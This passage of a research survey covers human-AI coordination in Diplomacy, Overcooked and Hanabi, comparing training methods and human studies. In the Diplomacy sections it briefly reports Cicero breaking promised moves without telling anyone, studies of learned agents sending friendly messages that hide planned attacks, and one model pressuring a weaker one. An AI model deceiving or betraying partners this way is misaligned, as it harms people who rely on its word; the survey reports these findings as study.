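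The comparison with BRBot is much less certain, because its 4-point gap from Diplodocus-High is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is nearly 6 points. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament does not clearly separate the two, or prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Diplodocus's advantage is clearer in the games among programs, but five of the eight agents in that group also used DiL-piKL, which may have made them easier for Diplodocus to work with. In the tournament itself, the contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

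### What the experts noticed

Three expert players each reviewed 28 of the tournament games, seven from each agent, without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak", so these judgements are a useful but imprecise check on the scores.

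According to the experts, DORA picked fights that it could not win alone and, in one game, attacked its only ally. One expert said that it misjudged what people were likely to do and did not account for "vindictiveness". DORA had learned by playing copies of itself, which care only about their future score and so have no reason to hold grudges as people often do. In a game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack.

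BRBot had almost the opposite problem. It offered support to everyone at once, so no particular player could tell that it wanted an alliance with them. Sometimes it supported other players' moves into its own centres. This is consistent with the researchers' worry about training too closely against a clone, since a person may see constant offers of support as meaningless or suspicious.

Diplodocus made mistakes with people too. Predicting people's next orders well does not by itself make an agent a dependable ally. Two experts complained that the High version kept proposing the same alliance to someone who had refused it, or made little effort to cooperate. One said that the Low version reconsidered its alliances every turn and sometimes lost the trust it had built.

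### Cicero and the full game

In full Diplomacy, players also have to negotiate in a language the others understand. Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), therefore learned from human messages as well as moves. Its language model trained first on internet text, then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games.

Cicero connected its messages to its plans through intents, which were sets of actions for Cicero and the person it was writing to. A planning module chose the intent, and the language model turned it into a message. For example, if Cicero planned to move into Bulgaria with Italy's help, it might ask Italy for support there. Filters then removed messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

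In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 76% of the messages from a plain dialogue model to be consistent with Cicero's plan. The share rose to 83% when the model also received the state of the game, and to 93% when it received the intent as well.

Cicero used a version of piKL in which the anchor also depended on the conversation. This anchor was a human policy that predicted what people do in a given position after a given exchange of messages. In one case, Cicero, playing France, suggested that it and England stop fighting. If England agreed, Cicero predicted an English retreat with 85% probability and moved its own fleet back. If England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and kept its defences in place. When England accepted on condition that Cicero leave two provinces open, the planner moved the fleet but did not expose the provinces. Like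 Diplodocus, Cicero used a smaller λ for its own actions than for its predictions of others.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who were not told when a game included an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. It modeled what its messages implied for the current turn, but not how they might affect a relationship over the whole game.

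### Was it honest, and did talking help?

The researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". It based each message on the action it planned at that moment, and its filters were more likely to block a revealing message than to produce a false one. But it could promise a move, change its plan after another conversation and make a different move without telling anyone.

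Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested Cicero in 24 further games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), against people who knew they might be talking to an AI. The researchers asked players to mark the lies they sent and the messages they received that looked like lies, and used a program to compare promises with the orders that followed.

| | Cicero's messages to people | People's messages to people |
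|---|---|---|
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

People trusted Cicero less even though it seemed to break its commitments less often. They may have been suspicious because they could often tell it was an AI. They also lied to it more, marking about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies, against about 2.0% of those to other people. The figures on broken commitments are rough, because only about half of the cases flagged by the detection program were real, and it could not detect a betrayed alliance unless someone had promised a specific move.

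Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but they filled about 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 games by chance. Cicero's advantage was clearer in comparisons with people who played the same country. As Austria, for example, it finished with an average of 7.9 centres, while people finished with 1.0.

Cicero's messages may have contributed little to its success. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero and varied how much some of them could communicate. The best form of communication added about 0.2 centres over random messages, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. These results suggest that Cicero's success depended more on its planning than on skilled negotiation, but they don't show how much language matters with people, who may refuse to cooperate with a silent or incoherent player.

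### Language models as players

Later agents have used general language models, which learn a broad human prior from their training text. That prior alone was not enough for the models of early 2025. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that only three of the models it tested, o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o, could finish a simplified single-player version of Diplomacy.

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with the older methods in *DipLLM*. Their agent chooses orders one unit at a time, so it never has to search through every combination. They trained it to imitate the actions recommended by piKL-hedge, which used a network trained on human games as its anchor. Against six simple human clones, the model scored 9.9% before this training and 29.4% after. General knowledge from text gave the agent a start, but it still needed to learn the game's strategy.

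In a no-press contest among programs, DipLLM scored 23.0%, Cicero 20.8% and DORA 5.7%. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. All the agents in this contest played without search, which had been an important part of Cicero. DipLLM also did well in a separate test against Cicero with search. These results show that DipLLM is strong against other programs, including some human-like ones, but they don't show that people would find it a good ally, because none of its opponents were people.

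Other projects have returned to negotiation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides a system that lets any language model play the full game without special training. Each model keeps a private diary, rates the other powers on a scale from enemy to ally, and records which agreements it plans to keep. In one case study, Kimi-K2, playing France, uses its stronger position to pressure a weaker model playing Italy. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics people and models use, such as reassuring another player about their position, and relates those tactics to success in the game.

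Reward can also change how a model uses the language it learned from people. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for such changes in models that learn Diplomacy by playing it. It examines patterns such as the cooperative language of alliances ("work together", "let's agree") and friendly messages that hide a planned attack. Both are familiar human tactics, so an agent can talk much as people do and still betray its partners.

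## Overcooked: training with a model of the human partner, or with many artificial ones

Players in the cooking game Overcooked share every point, so unlike players in Diplomacy, they have no reason to compete. Researchers use a simplified version to study zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner never met in training. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use the game this way. Researchers can use the game to test directly whether an AI needs data from people to be a good partner, or only practice with enough different artificial partners.

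### Five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues built the simplified game on a small grid. On each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps, or about a minute. There are five standard kitchens:

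| Layout | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily block each other. |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook has a separate area that suits different jobs. |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks must circle the same way or they collide. |
| Forced Coordination | One cook has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving counter. |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them round it, but less obvious. |

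### Practising with a clone

Carroll and colleagues trained an agent to work with people in three steps:

1. They recorded pairs of people playing, and kept about 16 games per layout. Each game lasted about three minutes, so this came to less than an hour of play per kitchen.
2. They split the games in half and trained a behavioural clone on each half. One clone became the agent's training partner. The other stood in for a person during tests.
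3. They used reinforcement learning to train the agent as an approximate best response to the training clone.

The clones sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone move at random after three steps in the same place. An agent that practised only with a competent clone often learned to let the clone do all the cooking. To prevent this, the researchers started training with self-play and gradually brought in the clone in every layout except Forced Coordination.

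They compared this agent with one trained by self-play and one from a population of three agents that had trained together. The other two agents did very well with the partners they had trained with, but with the test clone they struggled to match even a plain clone. The agent that had trained with a clone did much better, though not as well as an agent that had trained with the test clone itself. That gap shows how much performance is lost when the human model is inexact.

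The advantage was smaller when the agents played with people. Each of 60 volunteers played all five layouts with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both rivals in three layouts and about the same as the better one in the other two. It did best in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, where it also outscored pairs of people. In the other starting position, it had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone imitated people poorly, so the agent had trained for a partner unlike the volunteers.

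The researchers excluded 41 games, many because the person hardly tried to cook and instead got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06; the usual cutoff is 0.05). Real users may also test an assistant's limits, so the result with all the games is relevant too.

The agents' behaviour helps explain the scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots. It would wait for the person to serve the soup from that pot while the person was filling the other. In Coordination Ring, it usually acted as if everyone would circle in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and often followed the person's choice of route.

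### When a wrong model is worse than none

Carroll and colleagues also tried agents that plan ahead instead of learning by trial and error. One planner worked out the best joint plan, took the first step, saw what its partner did and planned again. It had no model of human behaviour and assumed an ideal partner. With the test clone it scored far below what was possible, largely because the clone moved more slowly than the plan assumed.

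Giving the planner an exact model of the test clone solved much of the problem. Giving it the training clone instead could make it perform worse than having no human model, even though both clones had learned from people playing in the same kitchen. To keep the calculations manageable, the researchers had made the planner and the clones always take their most likely action. Suppose the planner waits because its model predicts that the partner will step aside, but the partner waits too. Nothing changes, so both make the same choice again. Loops like this often lasted for the rest of the game.

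The researchers could run the planners in only two layouts, and a little randomness might have broken the loops. Still, the result shows that how much a human model helps depends on how the agent uses it. The learning agent had practised with a clone that behaved somewhat unpredictably, so it had less reason to rely on any one prediction.

That unpredictability may also explain the learning agent's success. The clone may have helped by leading the agent into more varied situations rather than by resembling a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of what self-play had lost.

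### Many partners and no human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind tested that possibility in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. In the first of two stages of their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), they trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start. Different runs can settle on different conventions, such as circling clockwise or anticlockwise. They saved three versions of each agent: one from before training, one that earned about half its final reward, and the finished one. The two earlier versions stand in for less skilled partners.

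They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to do well with the whole pool. If ρᵢ is the policy of partner i, the new agent's policy π should maximize the average score

(1/96) Σ u(π, ρᵢ).

Because the partners never change, the agent has to adapt to them. It can use its memory of the game so far to work out what kind of partner it has and respond accordingly.

The narrow corridor shows how much this can achieve. Suppose an agent meets the same person ten times, and that person always keeps to the same side. An agent that has practised with both kinds of partner guesses the first time and then copies the person, so it can expect 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 smooth passes. In Switzerland, where about 95% of people keep right, an agent that always keeps right can also expect 9.5. An agent that keeps right at the first meeting and then copies the person can expect 0.95 + 9 = 9.95. The human prior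 therefore adds 0.45 of a pass to what memory alone achieves, all of it at the first meeting. In Japan, the agent with only a memory would still expect 9.5, while the one that always keeps right would do badly.

A human prior is therefore most useful when an agent has little time to adapt, or when a first mistake would have serious consequences. In Overcooked, a collision wastes only a moment, which favours agents that can learn about their partner while playing.

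Training with less skilled partners made a large difference. In longer games of 540 steps with a human clone, FCP teams delivered an average of 10.6 soups. When Strouse and colleagues trained the agent only with finished partners, the average fell to 4.7. In games with a completely untrained partner, the same change lowered the average from 8.6 to 1.0. The number of runs used to build the pool of training partners mattered less. With the clone, teams averaged 8.4 soups when the pool came from four runs, 10.6 with 32 runs and 10.8 with 128.

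The researchers then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the FCP agent delivered the most soups on average, and did at least as well as every other team in each layout. People also preferred FCP to an agent trained with a human clone, though this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). One participant said some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck.

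Human data did have one benefit that didn't show up in the scores. People clearly preferred the clone-trained agent to an agent from a population that had trained together, even though the two delivered about as many soups with people.

FCP beat the clone-trained agent, which shows that a method using no human recordings can produce a good partner for people. The result is weaker evidence that such recordings have nothing to add, because it compared training with 96 varied partners to training with a single clone based on very little data. Strouse and colleagues collected only five games per layout, compared with about 16 in the earlier study, and used half of that data for the test clone. They suggested combining the two approaches and cited earlier work in which training with several human clones made agents more robust.

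### Different conventions and different kitchens

FCP relies on chance to make its partners different, whereas CoMeDi, which Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh introduced in 2023, explicitly trains them to follow different conventions. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners differed by comparing how eight from each pool would act in the same situations. On a scale where zero means that all eight behave identically, CoMeDi's partners scored 0.43 and FCP's 0.31.

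In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) instead add variety to the agent itself. One part of their agent watches the partner and chooses among several skills, and another part carries out the chosen skill. During training, the agent receives a bonus for the KL divergence between its actions under one skill and its average actions across all of them. This bonus encourages the skills to differ from one another, whereas the KL divergence in Diplomacy was used to penalize straying from human play. Ahmad and colleagues report that their agent outperformed competing agents when paired with artificial partners, a model that imitates human play, and real people.

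Jha and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchen instead of the partner. They trained a single agent by self-play across a huge number of computer-generated layouts. An agent that always trains in one kitchen can memorize a routine that works only with its copies, but that routine fails when the layout keeps changing. Carroll and colleagues had suggested a similar experiment in 2019 because they thought varied kitchens might force agents to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones that people use. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agent worked better with people.

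Agents trained in varied kitchens still developed some private conventions. Zhang and colleagues trained several such agents and put them in the same position in Counter Circuit, holding an onion below a pot. Some preferred to go left and others to use the pot. In a simpler game, where two players must meet at one of two goals, agents trained this way adjusted well to new goal locations but did worse with new partners.

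Zhang and colleagues therefore combined both kinds of variety in a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play. They trained partners by self-play across many kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of six of them, and then trained a new agent with this pool, again across many kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without much success. Zhang's method also trains the agent to predict the state of the game one step later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move.

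In one position, the resulting agent chose its pot according to its partner's skill. With an expert partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot, which held only one, and relied on the partner to bring the third. With a beginner, it tended to use a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

In the final test, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored highest, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It had never trained in those two kitchens, whereas four of the others, including FCP and CoMeDi, had trained specifically in them. By the measure above, its pool of partners, at 0.30, was slightly less varied than FCP's, so its success did not come simply from having the most diverse partners. But none of the six agents had learned from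 human data, so the test could not show whether such data would have improved the best one.

### A partner who only wants tomatoes

Yu and colleagues object to the assumption behind all these pools, that people will pursue the game's official score. To show how it can fail, they designed a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where three onions or three tomatoes make a soup worth 20 points, but a mixture is worth nothing. Tomatoes are further away, so cooking onions is the better strategy.

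When they trained an FCP pool in this kitchen, every partner in it learned to cook only onions. Different random starts mainly vary choices that don't affect the score, such as which way to circle. The less skilled versions add clumsy partners, but they too try to make onion soup, so the final agent had never needed to help anyone make anything else.

If an FCP agent's partner dislikes onions and puts two tomatoes in a pot, the agent adds an onion and ruins the soup. With a scripted partner that always added tomatoes, the FCP team averaged 15.6 points per game, less than the value of a single soup.

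Yu and colleagues' alternative, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives some of the training partners preferences of their own. These partners earn a private reward,

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ,

where each φ records whether a certain event has just happened, such as someone putting a tomato in a pot, and each w is the partner's liking for that event. The researchers draw the weights at random from short lists. A partner with +10 for adding tomatoes and −10 for adding onions will fill pots with tomatoes whatever the official score. Yu and colleagues trained 36 partners with such preferences, kept 18 that behaved very differently from one another, and added 18 ordinary ones. The final agent trained with this mixed pool and still aimed for the official reward. With the scripted tomato lover, its team averaged 277.9 points, nearly 14 soups.

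The researchers also proved that a suitable private reward can produce any fixed policy. For example, suppose a person makes a single choice, picking action a with probability π(a). If each action earns the reward α log π(a), plus a bonus for randomness also weighted by α, the best policy is proportional to exp(α log π(a)/α), which is π(a) itself. The same kind of formula was used to balance human habits against value in chess.

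The proof shows that private rewards are flexible enough, but it doesn't identify which preferences people are likely to have. In practice, the designers decide which preferences to cover when they list events and weights. They included tomatoes, so the pool contains partners who like tomatoes. They also gave small training bonuses in this kitchen for helping to complete a tomato soup. HSP therefore relies on human knowledge about what someone might care about in a kitchen, even though it uses no human recordings.

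Yu and colleagues tested the agents with the clones from the 2019 study and with 60 people, 12 per layout. The clones could not play the two layouts with tomatoes. The scores below are averages over the two starting positions.

| Layout | FCP with a clone | HSP with a clone | FCP with people | HSP with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 243 | 259 | 330 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 161 | 160 | 183 | 187 |
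| Counter Circuit | 94 | 107 | 123 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | – | – | 336 | 319 |
| Many Orders | – | – | 317 | 383 |

HSP's clearest gains with people were in Counter Circuit, where it passed more onions across the counter, and in Many Orders, where it made better use of a shared middle pot. It did not score higher in Distant Tomato, the kitchen that had motivated the method. The researchers had told people to score as highly as they could in these games, and a person with that goal can switch to onions. HSP's advantage in that kitchen was that it let people cook as they liked, which the score does not measure. It was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a pot already containing some, and participants generally considered it the best partner there.

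Training details also had a large effect. Earlier researchers' best reported scores with the same clones were about 113, 100 and 55 in the first three layouts. Yu and colleagues' own version of FCP beat these scores by much more than the gap between FCP and HSP. Comparing results from different research groups is therefore a poor way to judge which method is better.

### Handing over a parcel

*When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026) reports a similar gap in robotics. Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to take a parcel from a partner that was also learning. In two training runs, the robot succeeded in 95% and 90% of handovers with the partner it had trained with, but in only about 31% with scripted partners it had never encountered.

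The main cause was timing. Both lost reward by waiting, so the partner had learned to offer the parcel immediately, and the robot had learned to grab it at a fixed moment. When the researchers delayed the robot's own partner by one second and changed nothing else, success fell from 95% to 6% in one run and from 87% to 34% in the other. The 87% is from a repeat measurement, which was slightly lower than the first.

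Training had already included up to eight earlier versions of the partner, but they had the same timing. Even partners from the two separate runs had similar timing, because both were trained with a reward that penalized delay. Like the onion cooks, they differed only in ways that did not lower their reward.

Khoshnazar and colleagues fixed most of the problem by making the partner wait for a random time of up to one second before moving, without telling the robot how long. After further training, the robot succeeded in about 80% of handovers with the unfamiliar partners. With the same amount of extra training but no delays, it succeeded in only 35% in one run and 41% in the other. The random delays prepared the robot for late partners, but it still failed more than 95% of the time with partners that took the parcel back if the robot moved it too early. The unfamiliar partners were all simulated,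 so its success rate with people is unknown.

### What each method assumes about people

Training with a clone assumes that new partners will behave like the people in the recordings. FCP assumes that they want the official reward and differ mainly in skill and convention. HSP allows for partners who want other things, as long as the designers have listed the relevant events. The handover method allows for hesitation because its designers had found that timing mattered. Training in varied kitchens reduces the need for such assumptions, but some private conventions remain.

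In these kitchens, an agent can clearly become a good partner without human recordings, but it needs a great deal of simulated practice. Each of Strouse and colleagues' agents trained for a billion steps, which would take a person more than six years at the speed of their live games. Carroll and colleagues' agent beat self-play with less than an hour of recorded play per kitchen. None of these studies compared the best artificial pools with an equally varied pool of clones based on plenty of human data, which would be a fairer test of how useful the recordings are.

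Another limitation of these methods is that the final agents all train with partners whose policies are fixed. Some of these partners react to what the agent does, but none gradually learns its habits as a person would. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always tried to deliver soup by the same route, even if someone was standing in the way. People noticed and learned to stay out of its way. An agent trained with fixed partners cannot learn that being predictable can help a person work with it.

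## Hanabi: conventions that people share and conventions that machines invent

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Unlike an Overcooked agent, which can see the whole kitchen, a Hanabi player can see everyone's cards except their own, so players depend on one another to learn what they are holding. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the cards of that kind in another player's hand.

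Each card played correctly earns the team a point, so a perfect score is 25. Three wrong plays end the game, normally with a score of zero. The team starts with eight hints and earns another by discarding a card or completing a stack. In a two-player game, the team can discard at most 17 cards and still get a perfect score, which limits it to fewer than 30 hints. Describing 25 cards by colour and number would take 50 facts. One hint can cover several cards, but good players also agree on meanings beyond the literal ones. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. If partners only reveal a card's colour when that card can be played, "green" also means "play this".

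Programs that learn by self-play invent conventions that are much harder to guess. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint of "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card. An agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play the second card". Twelve agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but 2.52 with one another.

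### Other-play: shuffling the colours

Other-play discourages such private codes without using human data. Hu and colleagues explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same lever, earning 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A self-play agent settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its copy, but it averages only 1/9 of a point with an agent that picked one of the nine independently. The strangers do better with the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can both single out.

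Self-play looks for the policy π that maximizes u(π, π), the score with an exact copy. Other-play maximizes the average of

u(π, φ(π)),

where φ randomly relabels things that the rules treat alike. In Hanabi these are the five colours, which can be relabelled in 120 ways. During training, each agent sees its own random relabelling, so one agent's blue may be the other's green, and a code that depends on blue stops working.

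Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents were also trained to predict which of their cards were playable, other-play raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. But one agent found a loophole. It used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled.

The researchers also had 20 people from a board game club each play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams kept their points even if they lost all three lives, and they averaged 15.75 points with other-play and 9.15 with self-play. Other-play scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = 0.004).

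Other-play builds in the human habit of not expecting a stranger to know a private code, and it relies on designers to list what is interchangeable. But people share some conventions that the rules of a task don't mention. In the corridor game, left and right are interchangeable, so an other-play agent would expect to score 0.5 on either side and would have no reason to keep right in Switzerland.

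### Off-belief learning: taking hints literally

Off-belief learning restricts what an agent may read into its partner's past actions. The agent interprets them as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, but it plans as if both players will play well from now on. By Bayes' rule, its belief about its own hand after a hint is

P(hand | hint) ∝ P(hand) × π₀(hint | hand).

If π₀ acts at random, the hint rules out hands that do not fit it and reveals nothing else. Suppose a player learns that a card is green, and 40% of the green cards it could be are playable. An agent that assumes a random partner still believes the card is playable with probability 0.4. If it instead assumes that the partner gives this hint 60% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't, the probability rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.06), or 0.8. (These figures are invented.)

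Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob guesses which it is. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Self-play agents use the light as a code, but half of them use it to mean "cat" and half "dog", so agents that have not trained together often lose 10 points. An agent that plays as if its partner were completely random ends the game. An off-belief agent shows Bob the animal, because he will use what he sees, and earns 5 points with any agent trained the same way.

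The researchers then built a series of agents at successive levels. A level 1 agent assumes that past actions were random, a level 2 agent assumes that they came from a level 1 agent, and so on. Conventions develop gradually as each agent learns to expect the useful hints that the agent one level below gives. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi, including games with a behavioural clone of human players.

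| Training method | With its own copy | With agents from other runs | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Even at level 1, off-belief agents worked better with the clone than other-play agents did. The method assumes that people share useful facts and reason only a few steps about each other. In theory, when players take turns, each level has a single solution, so separate training runs should reach the same one. The proof doesn't cover the corridor game, where both players choose at once, so the method could settle on either side.

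### A hint about one card that means another

Fukushima and Puphal looked for conventions that off-belief agents and people share. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail if the player knew only what the hints literally said, then compared this with how often such plays did fail. When a level 5 agent played a card immediately after a hint about its colour, the literal chance of failure was 41.1%, but only 0.8% of these plays failed, a gap of 40.3 percentage points. In human games the gap was 40.9 points. The agents had so learned a common human convention, that a colour hint means "play this", without any human data.

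The off-belief learning agents had not learned the finesse, a convention in which a player hints at one card to get their partner to play another. People sometimes played a card they had received no hint about, right after a colour hint about another card. Based only on what the hints literally said, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. Level 5 agents rarely made such plays and gained little from them. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce this convention, because agents at each level interpret a hint only as agents one level below would have meant it.

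The people in these games belong to an online community that publishes and teaches the H-Group conventions, so they are not typical players. But these conventions let them coordinate with strangers. Across all plays, the gap was 22.1 points for pairs with almost no recorded experience together and 26.2 for the whole group.

### piKL3: using human data three times

An agent can learn such conventions directly from records of human games. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, combined this with the KL penalty from the chess and Diplomacy work in a method called piKL3. They began by training a clone on about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. It averaged 19.72 points with its own copy. They then used the penalty in three ways:

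1. To model players of different strengths, they added a search to the clone, with the clone itself as the anchor. They drew λ from ranges centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10, generated 250,000 new games and trained a second human model on them. It averaged from 21.81 points at the highest setting to 22.66 at the lowest.
2. They trained an agent as a best response to this model, with a light penalty (λ = 0.1) for straying from the original clone, to discourage it from exploiting the model's quirks.
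3. During play, the agent searches again before each move, with its own trained policy as the anchor and λ = 2. This search is meant to catch serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

The agent chooses the move with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a), where Q is the expected final score and τ is the move's probability under the anchor policy. Suppose one move is 90 times less likely than another under the anchor. At λ = 0.1, its expected score must be 0.45 points higher for it to be chosen. At λ = 2, it must be 2 × log 90, or about 9 points, higher. The final search therefore rarely changes the agent's usual play, but it can still do so when a mistake would lose the whole game.

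### Two tests with people

In the first test, 56 volunteers each played, in random order, with piKL3, a plain best response to the original clone, and a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. Usernames did not reveal which partner was human. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
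| 2 newcomers | 0 | 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Hu and colleagues say that both agents outperformed the human experts, but the evidence is weak. If we treat the three sets of games as independent, piKL3's lead of 2.64 points has a standard error of about 1.95, so it could easily be due to chance. Comparing each volunteer's own scores with different partners might be more precise. The difference between the two agents is clearly not significant.

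Expert volunteers did better with human experts than with either agent, by about 2.5 standard errors over the plain best response and about 1.7 over piKL3. The researchers suggest that experts follow a few well-known sets of conventions, and that most of them play on sites other than the one that supplied the data. The human prior that the agents learned fitted casual players better than experts.

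The researchers then invited experts to play up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. In 113 games with piKL3, the teams averaged 22.23 points and got a perfect score 31.9% of the time. In 111 games with the plain best response, they averaged 21.21 points and got a perfect score 22.5% of the time. Neither difference was significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.097 for points and 0.058 for perfect games). Judging by the standard errors, these tests appear to be one-sided, meaning they only test whether piKL3 is better. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.19 and 0.11.

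These results suggest but don't establish that piKL3 is a better partner for experts. They also can't show which of its three stages helped, because nobody tested the stages separately with people.

### Which partners people liked

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared a learned agent, trained with other-play, to a program that followed hand-written rules. Participants did not know which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but participants generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants found it unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well.

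*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, in which 241 people played four games with each of two agents drawn from a group of eight. Off-belief agents, which are learned, received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, which showed that people don't object to learned agents as such. Other-play received low ratings, about the same as a rule-based program that used common human conventions, so the earlier preference for rules was less clear here.

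The score that a person and an agent achieved together correlated only weakly with the person's rating of the agent. When an agent that moved at random was excluded, the correlation was 0.20, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Obvious mistakes seemed to matter more. Participants could press a button when a partner's move looked questionable, and 43% of the presses after an agent played a card were for cards that hints had already shown to be unplayable.

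Siu and colleagues also estimated that if an agent discarded cards known to be playable one percentage point more often, its rating would fall by 9 points out of 35. But no agent except the random one did this in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so that estimate goes well beyond the data. They also left out clones and piKL3 because these were not publicly available, so the experiment can't show whether people prefer partners that learned from human games.

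### A shared test with simulated people

As with Overcooked, results from different research groups are hard to compare. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer a common test that uses human proxies. To build the proxies, they trained clones on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games between people who use the H-Group conventions. They then improved the clones by self-play, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original human policy.

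The penalty made the proxies much more reliable and left most of their human habits intact. The original two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with their own copies, while the finished proxies scored zero in at most 0.1% of games. The proxies still predicted 63% of human moves, compared with 67% for the clones. An agent trained with the same settings as one of the proxies, but without the penalty, played badly with both proxies and clones.

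Entrants can't download the proxies, but they can play 1,000 games with them online. The researchers released only 3,079 human games, 1,858 of them for two players, to encourage methods that need little human data. They tested several methods in the two-player game:

| Method | Human data used | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone | full collection | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 |
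| Best response to a clone | released games | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 |
| Clone improved by self-play with a KL penalty | released games | 12.76 |
| Plain self-play | none | 10.16 |
| Clone alone | released games | 2.12 |

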